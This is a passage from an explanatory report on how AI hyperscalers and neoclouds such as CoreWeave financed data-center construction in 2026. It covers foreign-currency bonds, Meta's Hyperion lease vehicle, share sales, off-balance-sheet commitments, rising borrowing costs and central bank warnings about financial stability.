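The swap removes the company's exchange-rate risk, but the company loses the low euro interest rate. If the benchmark five-year rate is 3.3% in euros and 4.5% in dollars, the bank charges roughly the difference, so the company pays about 5.5% in dollars plus a fee. It saves money only if European investors accept a narrower spread than American ones. A company that earns enough in euros can skip the swap and pay its bondholders from European revenue.

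Alphabet's bond sales in Asia in November show how much borrowing costs depend on local interest rates. The banks' first guidance for bonds due in 2036 was 5.50% in Hong Kong dollars and 3.65% in Singapore dollars, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). Alphabet was equally likely to repay both, but Hong Kong's interest rates stay close to American ones because its currency is tied to the US dollar.

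Foreign-currency bonds can reach investors who still have room for more hyperscaler debt. A Dutch insurer, for example, owes its customers euros, so it prefers bonds that pay euros and may hold few hyperscaler bonds. In August, hyperscalers still made up a far smaller share of the euro bond index than of the dollar index. But an international fund manager that applies one limit per company across all currencies can't hold more of a company's debt just because the company issues it in euros.

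By early October, hyperscalers had raised $48 billion in European currencies in 2026, more than triple the total for all of 2025, according to Apollo's *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout*. Brill puts the total for all foreign currencies at about $71 billion, which suggests that about $23 billion came from outside Europe, if he and Apollo count the same companies. Alphabet sold ¥576.5 billion of bonds in Japan in May, according to *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) by its law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. It also sold A$5.5 billion of bonds in Australia in August.

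Alphabet's first sterling sale, in February, included a bond that matures in 100 years. Pension funds and insurers that want very long bonds can buy it without taking much more interest-rate risk than they would with a forty-year bond. At a yield of 6%, the payments from the first forty years make up about 90% of the price, because later payments are worth very little today. If the yield rose by one percentage point, the price would fall by roughly 14%, compared with 13% for a forty-year bond. Buyers do have to trust that Alphabet will still be paying decades from now.

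### Orders in other currencies

The table shows the foreign-currency sales that have available order totals. The figures for Amazon's euro bonds are estimates based on IFR's total. The Asian ratios are rough because they use early orders and the smallest amounts Alphabet was considering.

| 2026 | Company | Currency | Amount | Orders | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Amazon | euro | about $17 billion | $32–39 billion | about 2 |
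| September | Amazon | sterling | £4.25 billion | £10.65 billion | 2.5 |
| 2 November | Alphabet | euro | €6 billion | just over €17 billion | 2.8 |
| 4 November | Meta | euro | €9 billion | €53 billion | 5.9 |
| 12 November | Alphabet | Hong Kong dollar | at least HK$8 billion | over HK$24 billion | about 3 |
| 12 November | Alphabet | Singapore dollar | at least S$1.5 billion | over S$2.5 billion | about 1.7 |

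Amazon's first sterling bond sale drew notably weaker demand than Alphabet's had in February, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN)’s Debut Sterling Bond Sale Prices Bigger, But Demand Cools* (2026). This resembles the decline in the dollar market, but it may also reflect Alphabet's higher rating and the absence of Amazon bonds longer than 19 years. Amazon's final ratio of orders to bonds sold was 2.5, compared with 1.6 in its July dollar sale, although it sold far fewer bonds in sterling.

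Orders for Meta's first euro bond sale far exceeded the previous European corporate record, €31 billion for the brewer AB InBev in 2016, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*. Two days earlier, Alphabet, which had higher credit ratings, attracted about half as many orders per euro of bonds.

The prices explain much of the difference. Meta's spreads over the euro benchmark were 1.39 to 1.50 times as wide as Alphabet's on bonds of similar maturity. Its 2044 bond, for example, paid 263 basis points over the benchmark, while Alphabet's 2045 bond paid 185. Because the benchmark makes up most of the yield, Meta's yields were only 0.27 to 0.77 percentage points higher. Even if the largest gap applied to all €9 billion, Meta would pay an extra €69 million a year, out of about €479 million in total interest.

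The gap between the two companies' spreads, measured in percentage points, was widest on long bonds. Ehsan suggests that lenders charged Meta the most for the distant years when AI's returns are hardest to forecast. But the ratio between the spreads hardly changed with maturity, so lenders seem to have set Meta's spread higher than the other company's by about the same proportion whether they were lending for five years or twenty.

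Alphabet's Hong Kong orders were weaker than they first appear. Of the HK$24 billion, HK$12.78 billion came from the banks arranging the sale, which had an interest in its success. Excluding the arranging banks' orders, the ratio was about 1.4 in Hong Kong and about 1.1 in Singapore. These orders were from the first morning, and more may have followed.

Demand abroad depended mainly on the borrower and how much it offered to pay, as demand for dollar bonds did after July. It did not fall steadily over the year.

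### Meta's Hyperion data center

A company can also have a data center built with money that others borrow. Meta did this in October 2025 for Hyperion, a very large site in Louisiana. Its partner was Blue Owl, an investment firm that specializes in private lending and property.

Blue Owl's side of the deal set up a $30 billion vehicle. Bloomingbit's *Another AI bubble theory*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that the vehicle borrowed $27 billion from PIMCO, BlackRock, Apollo and other investors, and that Blue Owl provided the other $3 billion as equity.

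When Meta announced the deal, it said funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80% of the joint venture that owns the site and Meta would keep 20%. Meta rents the whole site once it is ready, and the lenders expect the joint venture to repay them from the rent.

Meta committed to an initial lease of only four years, with options to extend. Four years of rent is very unlikely to repay $27 billion, and few other tenants could use a site that large, so the lenders needed more protection. Meta therefore guaranteed part of the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves during that time and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap.

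That guarantee matters to the lenders because debt supplied 90% of the vehicle's money. If the assets it paid for lost just over 10% of their value, the lenders might not recover all they are owed.

Two accounting rules keep the debt off Meta's balance sheet. First, a company has to include another entity's debts in its own accounts if it both controls the decisions that most affect the entity's results and bears a significant part of its gains or losses. Meta owns a minority of the joint venture and treats Blue Owl's funds as the party in control. Under the second rule, Meta doesn't record a lease until it can use the building. It then records the rent for the period it is reasonably certain to stay, and adds a payment under the guarantee only if it will probably have to make one.

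This arrangement usually costs more than an ordinary bond. The vehicle's lenders want extra yield because they have a claim only on the rent and the guarantee, not a general claim on Meta's profits. One extra percentage point on $27 billion would add $270 million a year to Meta's rent. Blue Owl also expects a return on its equity. In exchange, Meta can leave if it no longer needs the site, and its reported debt is lower. The Financial Times wrote that Meta found it easier to raise another $30 billion in the bond market a few weeks later. That sale, in October 2025, drew $125 billion of orders, though nobody knows how many Meta would have lost if Hyperion's debt had been its own.

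Companies can finance chips in the same way. Bloomingbit reports that xAI was preparing a vehicle of about $20 billion to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. Debt was to provide $12.5 billion, or 63%, a much smaller share than at Hyperion. Lenders had good reason to want a smaller share of debt in this deal, because chips lose value faster than buildings and xAI was far less creditworthy than Meta.

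### What the $1.65 trillion includes

Such commitments had reached $1.65 trillion at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, published on 21 July 2026 in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026). Nikkei used the companies' latest accounts and some estimates, and found that the total had grown eightfold in four years. Meta's share was about $420 billion and Oracle's was $273.3 billion.

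Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, rebuilt the number from the companies' filings two days later. It has two nearly equal parts:

- **$821.4 billion of leases that have not begun.** The companies have agreed to rent data centers and other assets that are not ready for use.
- **$829.2 billion of purchase and construction commitments.** These are contracts for chips, servers, power, building work and many other goods and services that suppliers have yet to deliver.

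Neither part is money the companies have borrowed. Leung puts their borrowings at $430 billion. Nikkei compared its total with "roughly $1.35 trillion in debt" on the balance sheets, but that number covers all liabilities, including unpaid bills, taxes and wages.

Several outlets made the figure sound worse. *Concerns grow over AI giants' hidden debts* (Chivers, 2026) and *After a 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026) used the terms "debt" and "hidden borrowing". *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) carried a headline about the trick that in 2001 brought down Enron, an energy company that had used vehicles to conceal its losses and debts. But the companies disclose these commitments in the notes to their accounts, which is how Leung and Nikkei could both calculate the total.

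Adding up future payments also makes them look larger than a loan with the same payments. If a company promises to pay $1 billion a year for fifteen years, the total is $15 billion. At an interest rate of 5.5%, those payments are worth about $10 billion today, and a loan repaid on the same schedule would first appear in the accounts at that amount. Some contracts in Nikkei's total run for as long as thirty years, so the difference can be large.

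The leases are more like debt than the purchase contracts are. A company that has agreed to rent a data center for fifteen years has to pay whether or not AI earns it any money, as it would with a bond. Under a purchase contract, the supplier still has to deliver, and the buyer can sometimes cancel for a fee. At the end of 2025, the rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of future lease payments at the five companies, including $662 billion for leases that had not begun, according to Fortune (2026). By July, Ma reported, Moody's had raised its total by about a quarter to $1.2 trillion, including more than $820 billion for data centers under construction. The new total agrees with Leung's figure. Moody's described these obligations as equivalent to debt but did not think they put the companies' investment-grade ratings at immediate risk.

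Leung added that Alphabet's next filing raised the total to $2.14 trillion, an increase of about $490 billion in one quarter. Robin Wigglesworth of the Financial Times estimated that hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet commitments rose from about $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a quarter, according to Wallstreetcn's *科技巨头隐藏了1.5万亿美元AI债务*.

Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, thought off-balance-sheet arrangements were modest compared with the companies' cash flows. He told City AM (*Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount*) that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would generate almost $700 billion of operating cash between them in 2026. Nikkei's total, which includes Oracle, equals a little under two and a half years of that cash, and much of the total falls due far later. His argument is weaker for Oracle, whose commitments were about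 twice its already large debt.

Nikkei's total may also exclude some risk. It includes the rent a company has promised to pay, but not the debt of the vehicle that owns the building. At Hyperion, the promised rent may cover only the first four years, while the lenders depend on Meta staying much longer or paying under its guarantee.

### New shares

A share sale makes lenders safer, because the company never has to repay the money it raises. It may therefore make bond buyers more willing to lend to a company they think is borrowing too much. Shareholders stand to gain if AI is a great success, so they may also provide money when bond buyers hesitate.

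A company that sells shares permanently gives up part of its future profits, so selling shares costs more than borrowing if the data centers succeed and less if they disappoint. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion earns $40 billion a year and needs another $50 billion. If it borrows at 5.5%, it pays $2.75 billion of interest a year and eventually has to repay the $50 billion. If it sells shares instead, the new investors own 4.8% of the company, and their share of its current profit is $1.9 billion a year. If profits double, their share rises to $3.8 billion a year, which is more than the interest on the bonds.

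Alphabet began a very large share sale in June 2026, five weeks before Amazon's weak bond sale. Alphabet (2026) priced it at $84.75 billion, and it grew to $90 billion when the banks used their options to buy more. By Cleary Gottlieb's account it had four parts:

| Part | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold through banks | $20.7 billion |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $19.3 billion |
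| Private sale of shares to Berkshire Hathaway | $10 billion |
| Program to sell shares gradually on the market | up to $40 billion |

The first three parts raised $50 billion before fees in early June. Alphabet expected to start the fourth only in the third quarter and to use the proceeds mainly for taxes due when employees receive shares. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* therefore subtracted $30 billion from the original $80 billion plan and treated $50 billion as the figure that mattered to investors. But if Alphabet had been paying those taxes in cash, the fourth part still leaves it with more money for data centers.

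Alphabet's preferred stock pays investors 6.25% a year until May 2029, when it automatically converts into ordinary shares. Each $50 invested becomes 0.1408 Class A shares if the share price is about $355 or lower, and 0.1126 if it is about $444 or higher. Investors therefore lose money on the shares if the price at conversion is below $355, and gain only if it is above $444. Dividends on the $19.3 billion of preferred stock come to about $1.2 billion a year. The 6.25% rate is higher than the 5.30% Amazon paid on its ten-year bonds in July, but Alphabet will settle with shares instead of repaying cash.

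Oracle relied more heavily on shares relative to its size. In February, Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45–50 billion during the year, about half of it from equity, to keep its investment-grade rating. That month it sold about $5 billion of convertible preferred stock alongside $25 billion of bonds. It completed a $20 billion program of gradual share sales between June and August and sold another $10 billion of shares in November, EconoTimes reported. In total, it raised about $35 billion from equity in 2026, the same amount it borrowed in dollar bonds.

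S&P might well have rated Oracle junk if the company had not sold $30 billion of shares after May. In May, Oracle's debt was about 4.3 times its annual EBITDA of roughly $30 billion. Borrowing the $30 billion instead would have raised that ratio to about 5.3, far above the 4.5 at which S&P could downgrade it.

In November, Oracle sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the previous Friday's closing price. To raise the same amount at the closing price, it would have needed to sell only about 76.5 million. The extra shares were worth almost $1.3 billion at that price, equal to about nineteen months of interest on $10 billion at 8%. Shareholders recovered some of that value when the stock rose 6% the next day. Moadel (2026), in *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding*, attributed the rise to the end of uncertainty about Oracle's funding.

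Oracle had tried to end that uncertainty in February, when it said it did not expect to sell any more bonds in 2026. It repeated this in its March results, but then borrowed another $10 billion in November. Days before that sale, it set a new ceiling of $20 billion on the money it would raise from the capital markets through its 2030 financial year, excluding refinancing. The November share and bond sales used up all of it. Oracle plans to cover near-term needs with customers' advance payments, hardware that customers supply, and credit from suppliers. Investors have reason to doubt that these sources will be enough, because Oracle sold bonds in November after saying it did not expect to.

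Meta followed in late October with a plan to raise up to $95 billion, the largest share sale in its history (Almazora, 2026, *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*). About $60 billion was to come from new non-voting shares (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*), with those sales due to start in early 2027 (Telecompaper, *Meta announces plans to sell nearly USD 100 bln in new shares*). Meta also offered $22.5 billion of ordinary shares through forward sales, in which a company agrees the terms now and usually receives the cash when it delivers the shares later. Even so, S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative four days later, and Meta's dollar bonds still carried very wide spreads in November.

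### How much pressure the other routes removed

The five hyperscalers had sold about $208 billion of dollar bonds in 2026 by early November. They had also raised roughly $88 billion in foreign currencies, and share sales by Alphabet and Oracle had brought in at least $85 billion. If the companies had raised the foreign currency and share sale money in dollar bonds instead, they would have had to sell over 80% more of those bonds.

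Share sales helped lenders the most, because they replaced debt and left the companies better able to repay what they already owed. But they did not reduce investors' overall dependence on AI. A pension fund that buys new Alphabet shares has more money invested in the same data centers, and some of Goldman Sachs's clients count shares and bonds toward the same limit.

Foreign-currency bonds gave the companies partial relief by reaching insurers and pension funds that need euros or sterling, but they added as much to the companies' total debt as dollar bonds would have. Some of the buyers probably bought fewer dollar bonds as a result, since foreign investors were already among the largest owners of American corporate debt.

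Data-center vehicles mostly moved investors' exposure to the hyperscalers to another part of the market. Hyperion's lenders included PIMCO and BlackRock, two of the world's largest bond managers, and they depend on Meta for repayment. Funds that count Hyperion's debt toward their limit on Meta have less room to buy Meta's next bond, and funds that don't count it may have more exposure to Meta than they realize.

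## Effects on other borrowers, Treasury yields and AI construction

Most hyperscalers could easily pay the higher yields that investors demanded, and they could also sell shares or borrow in other currencies. Smaller companies in the same business already paid much higher rates and had less profit to absorb an increase.

### CoreWeave and other weaker AI borrowers

CoreWeave is a "neocloud", one of several newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. In June 2026 it sold bonds due in 2032 at a yield of 9.675% (EconoTimes (2026), *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*). The yield was still about 10% in July, but on 14 October it reached nearly 15% and CoreWeave's shares fell by about 16% (Huxiu (2026), *CoreWeave，撕开了AI算力债务狂欢的第一道裂缝*). By 6 November the yield had passed 16% (Owen (2026), *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*).

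The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt with five-year CDS also rose, from about 547 basis points at the end of June to 881 on 12 October, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). By the same calculation as for Oracle, the implied chance of default within five years rose from about 38% to 55%, though these are again upper estimates. A week later Econbrowser quoted an estimate above 60%, which corresponds to a CDS price of roughly 1,000 basis points.

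Amazon's weak sale in July is unlikely to have directly caused the fall in CoreWeave's bonds, which happened mostly in October. Borrowing had also been getting cheaper for such companies just before July. Applied Digital, which was building a data center for CoreWeave, borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% in June, compared with 10% the previous November (Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Higher Treasury yields explain only a little of the fall. The ten-year yield rose by about 0.7 percentage points between Amazon's sale and 14 October, while CoreWeave's yield rose by about five.

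The hyperscalers' wider spreads may still have added to the pressure, because when stronger companies pay more to borrow, weaker ones have to raise their yields to attract the same investors. In early November, investors could earn 8.65% on an investment-grade Oracle bond. CoreWeave's 2032 bonds, which Moody's rates four steps below investment grade, had offered only about one percentage point more in June.

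CoreWeave is more exposed to higher rates than a hyperscaler because it has no large older business to pay its interest. In the third quarter it had operating income of $207 million and interest costs of $846 million (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Its debt had more than doubled in nine months, from $21.6 billion to $46.9 billion. One extra percentage point of interest on all of that debt would cost $469 million a year. CoreWeave also couldn't put off borrowing until rates fell, because its free cash flow in the first half of the year was −$10.45 billion.

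The profit from a debt-funded data center depends heavily on the interest rate. The data center from the earlier examples costs $10 billion and brings in $3 billion a year after running costs. Suppose a company borrows the full cost and repays it in equal yearly payments over five years, because the chips may be worth little after that. At 7% interest, it pays $2.44 billion a year and keeps about $560 million, but at 15% it pays $2.98 billion and keeps only $17 million.

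CoreWeave reduces its risk by signing up customers before it buys chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Patterson and Mallaby explain that a customer such as Amazon or Google then has to keep paying even if it no longer needs the chips. CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted revenue at the end of September, and told MarketWatch that this "more than supports all of our debt obligations".

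Lenders seem to trust those contracts more than they trust CoreWeave. In November the company was arranging a loan backed by customer contracts at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its junk bonds, and expected the loan to get an investment-grade rating. Lenders on such a loan have first claim on the customers' payments. Owners of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds depend on what is left, so each new loan of this kind can weaken their position.

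The contracts don't remove all the risk. Patterson and Mallaby estimate that AI chips are worth about half their original price after three years, which is enough to repay a five-year loan if the decline continues at that pace. But if newer chips make the old ones obsolete sooner, a customer may not renew, or may renew only at a much lower rent. A hyperscaler that wants to save money can also let its contracts with outside suppliers expire before it closes its own data centers.

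Trouble at one neocloud can also spread to companies that depend on it. If CoreWeave stopped paying rent, Applied Digital would need rent from a new tenant to pay the interest on its own junk bonds. Nvidia could lose chip sales to CoreWeave and money on the CoreWeave shares it owns. Huxiu put the combined debt of Nebius, IREN, TeraWulf and other neoclouds at more than $58.9 billion. That is less than a fifth of what the hyperscalers were expected to raise from bonds in 2026.

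### Amazon's sale and Treasury yields

Bank of America wrote that Amazon's July sale helped lift the ten-year Treasury yield by eight basis points, Gerut reported. A large corporate bond sale can do this in several ways:

- Investors sell Treasuries to pay for the new bonds, which raises Treasury yields.
- A company that expects to borrow soon can protect itself against rising yields by selling Treasuries, or contracts tied to them, and buying them back when it sells its bonds.
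- Banks holding unsold corporate bonds can sell Treasuries to protect themselves until they find buyers.

Only the first of these has a lasting effect. Companies and banks hedge by selling Treasuries, which pushes yields up for a few hours or days, and yields fall again when they buy the Treasuries back.

These effects come from the amount a company borrows, so weaker demand for its bonds does not add to them. An investor who refuses to buy Amazon's bonds may keep Treasuries instead, which helps hold Treasury yields down. Weak demand matters to the government only if the company responds by offering a spread wide enough to draw investors out of Treasuries.

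War and higher oil prices could also explain the eight-basis-point rise in Treasury yields. Fortune reported on 8 July that Iran had struck 85 US military sites in the Gulf, that stocks had fallen worldwide and that oil prices had jumped. Higher oil prices raise expected inflation, so lenders want higher yields. War can also lower yields by sending investors into Treasuries, but yields had risen during the fighting in March. If the strikes came after US trading closed on 7 July, however, they can't explain a rise on the day of Amazon's sale. Bank of America said only that the sale "helped" raise yields, so there may have been other causes.

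The size of the Treasury market makes a lasting effect of eight basis points hard to believe. Patterson and Mallaby put the market at almost $32 trillion and the government's deficit at almost $2 trillion a year. Amazon's $25 billion sale was therefore less than 0.1% of the market, and the government borrows that much about every five days. If every $25 billion permanently added eight basis points, the deficit alone would raise yields by more than six percentage points a year. A brief jump is more plausible, because Amazon's sale was a surprise, while the government announces its auctions in advance.

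AI borrowing as a whole could have a larger effect. In August, after the thirty-year Treasury yield reached 5.31%, its highest since 2007, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones. He also announced that the Treasury would buy back some of its own long-term debt. Patterson and Mallaby agreed that AI bonds were probably raising Treasury yields slightly, because many fund managers can buy either, but they thought the deficit, inflation and uncertainty about government policy mattered more. Mallaby argued that Bessent had the problem backwards and that heavy government borrowing was making data centers more expensive to build.

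Hyperscaler bonds may have raised Treasury yields a little, but they weren't the main reason for the later rise in yields. The ten-year yield reached 5.31% on 5 October, during a twelve-week period in which none of the highly rated hyperscalers sold dollar bonds. In September the Federal Reserve had raised its interest rate for the first time since 2023, and investors expected further increases because of inflation.

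### What ordinary companies paid

Spreads did not widen across the whole investment-grade market, as they would have if investors had become reluctant to lend to companies in general. Brill put the average spread in the high 70s of basis points at the end of November, about the same as in late September, although Meta and Oracle had sold bonds at very wide spreads in between. He also cited figures from SIFMA, a securities industry trade body, showing that US companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, almost 30% more than a year earlier.

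Hyperscalers made up only about 5% of the index, so a 40-basis-point widening in their spreads would have raised the index's average spread by just two basis points if other spreads had stayed the same. A squeeze on the other 95% would have been easy to see in the average.

Ordinary companies paid more to borrow because Treasury yields, to which the spread is added, had risen. Any effect of AI borrowing on Treasury yields would therefore reach these companies, and also homebuyers, since mortgage rates tend to follow the ten-year Treasury yield. Brill noted that total yields on investment-grade bonds were higher than they had been for about 80% of the past decade. He thought these yields were attracting investors who care more about total income than about the spread.

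Conditions were worse for the weakest companies. MarketWatch reported that the average spread on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk scale, rose from 9.04 percentage points in early May to 12.67 on 13 October. The average for all US junk bonds was 3.16 points. CoreWeave is rated above CCC, but Brian Therien, an analyst at the investment firm Edward Jones, said its bonds were "trading more like triple-C".

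CCC-rated companies have trouble whenever interest rates rise, so their wider spreads don't show that AI borrowing was crowding them out. Spreads on stronger junk bonds had moved much less, which is consistent with investors avoiding particular companies. Still, junk borrowers have to refinance at the new rates as their debt falls due. David Royal, chief investment officer of the financial firm Thrivent, told MarketWatch that many of these companies borrow for short periods, "but you can't refinance it at 15%".

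### Warnings from central banks

The Bank of England warned in July about AI companies' complex and opaque debt, Radio Royal reported. It happened to publish that assessment on the day of Amazon's bond sale (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Its next assessment, the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, put more emphasis on how losses could spread.

The Bank described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought this made stress in one area more likely to reach others. Financing is circular when companies are one another's customers, suppliers and investors. Nvidia, for example, owns a stake in CoreWeave. Oracle's dependence on OpenAI is another close link.

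The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). These figures imply total issuance of about $3.8 trillion, so the Bank must be counting bonds worldwide. It expected AI companies to need more money in 2027, and thought their demand for capital might already be pushing up interest rates globally.

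The Bank also estimated that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this figure covers SpaceX as well as the usual five companies and is not a forecast of losses. The total includes guarantees, leases and orders for equipment. Leung's latest figure for commitments and his figure for borrowings add up to roughly $2.6 trillion. The Bank's total is well above this, probably in part because the Bank counts more companies and more kinds of commitment.

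The Bank found that a sharp fall in technology shares in November had limited effects on other markets and that the British financial system had coped. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, and some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. The Bank warned that a more severe shock could force global investors to sell other assets, including government bonds.

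Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, found in March that hyperscalers were paying for a rising share of their spending with debt. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) quoted them as writing that off-balance-sheet deals "strengthen links between hyperscalers and non-bank investors". These investors include insurers and private credit funds. European insurers and pension funds also buy hyperscaler bonds, so some of the losses from a default would fall outside the United States.

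Slok was less worried about a crisis like that of 2008. He told Patterson and Mallaby that the investment banks that got into trouble then had leverage of more than 30 times, while the private credit funds that finance many data centers can't legally borrow more than twice their own capital. A bank with leverage of 30 times loses all its capital if its assets fall in value by about 3%. A fund that has borrowed twice its capital can lose a third of its assets before its lenders lose anything. Insurers are also safer than banks in one respect, since most of their customers can't demand their money back overnight.

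Apollo has an interest in defending private credit, but the difference in leverage is real. It makes a sudden collapse of lenders less likely, though investors could still lose a lot of money. Slok pointed to a more fragile part of the system, the investors who have borrowed heavily to profit from small price differences and who hold almost 10% of Treasuries. They could have to sell quickly if markets became volatile.

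### Whether borrowing costs slowed construction

The hyperscalers increased their spending plans after July. Three weeks after its weak bond sale, Amazon added $20 billion to its planned capital expenditure for 2026. In the autumn, both Amazon and Alphabet expected to spend even more in 2027. This is unsurprising, because the extra interest was tiny compared with the cost of building.

Even CoreWeave, whose bonds had recently yielded more than 16%, planned to build more. In November it raised the bottom of its range for 2026 capital expenditure from $35 billion to $37 billion and kept the top at $39 billion. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that "at current yields" CoreWeave did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027. For funding, it instead expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits over the next three months, and it had set up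 a program to sell up to 35 million new shares.

Customers that pay in advance are in effect lending to CoreWeave, which can then keep building even when bond investors won't lend to it at a rate it can afford. If those customers are hyperscalers, they may have to borrow more themselves, which would move some of the debt back to the companies that can borrow most cheaply.

Brill wrote that the industry's pace of investment still depends partly on whether investors remain willing to buy so many bonds. He also described lenders asking for faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral, and preferring finished data centers to ones under construction. These conditions can slow a developer more than a higher interest rate does.

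A developer with $1 billion of its own money can build $5 billion of data centers at once if lenders cover 80% of construction costs, but only $2.5 billion if they cover 60%, whatever the interest rate. Faster repayment has a similar effect. A company that borrows $10 billion at 7% and repays it over four years instead of five pays $2.95 billion a year, almost as much as it would pay over five years at 15%.

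The announced plans don't rule out Brill's view, because the companies had already committed much of their 2026 spending by the time spreads widened. Higher borrowing costs would first lead companies not to start some new projects, and those projects may never appear in an earnings statement.

Political obstacles to data centers could also slow construction. Owen cites a CNBC report that linked the rise in AI borrowing costs in early November to new obstacles of this kind. Delays postpone the revenue that lenders are counting on, so slower construction can both cause higher borrowing costs and result from them.

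CoreWeave is likely to show the effect of tighter credit before the hyperscalers do. Agrawal projected that it would take on less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt through 2027, compared with at least $37 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 alone. If customers stopped paying in advance, or lenders wanted more than 7.5% on loans backed by customer contracts, CoreWeave would have to sell many more shares or build less.
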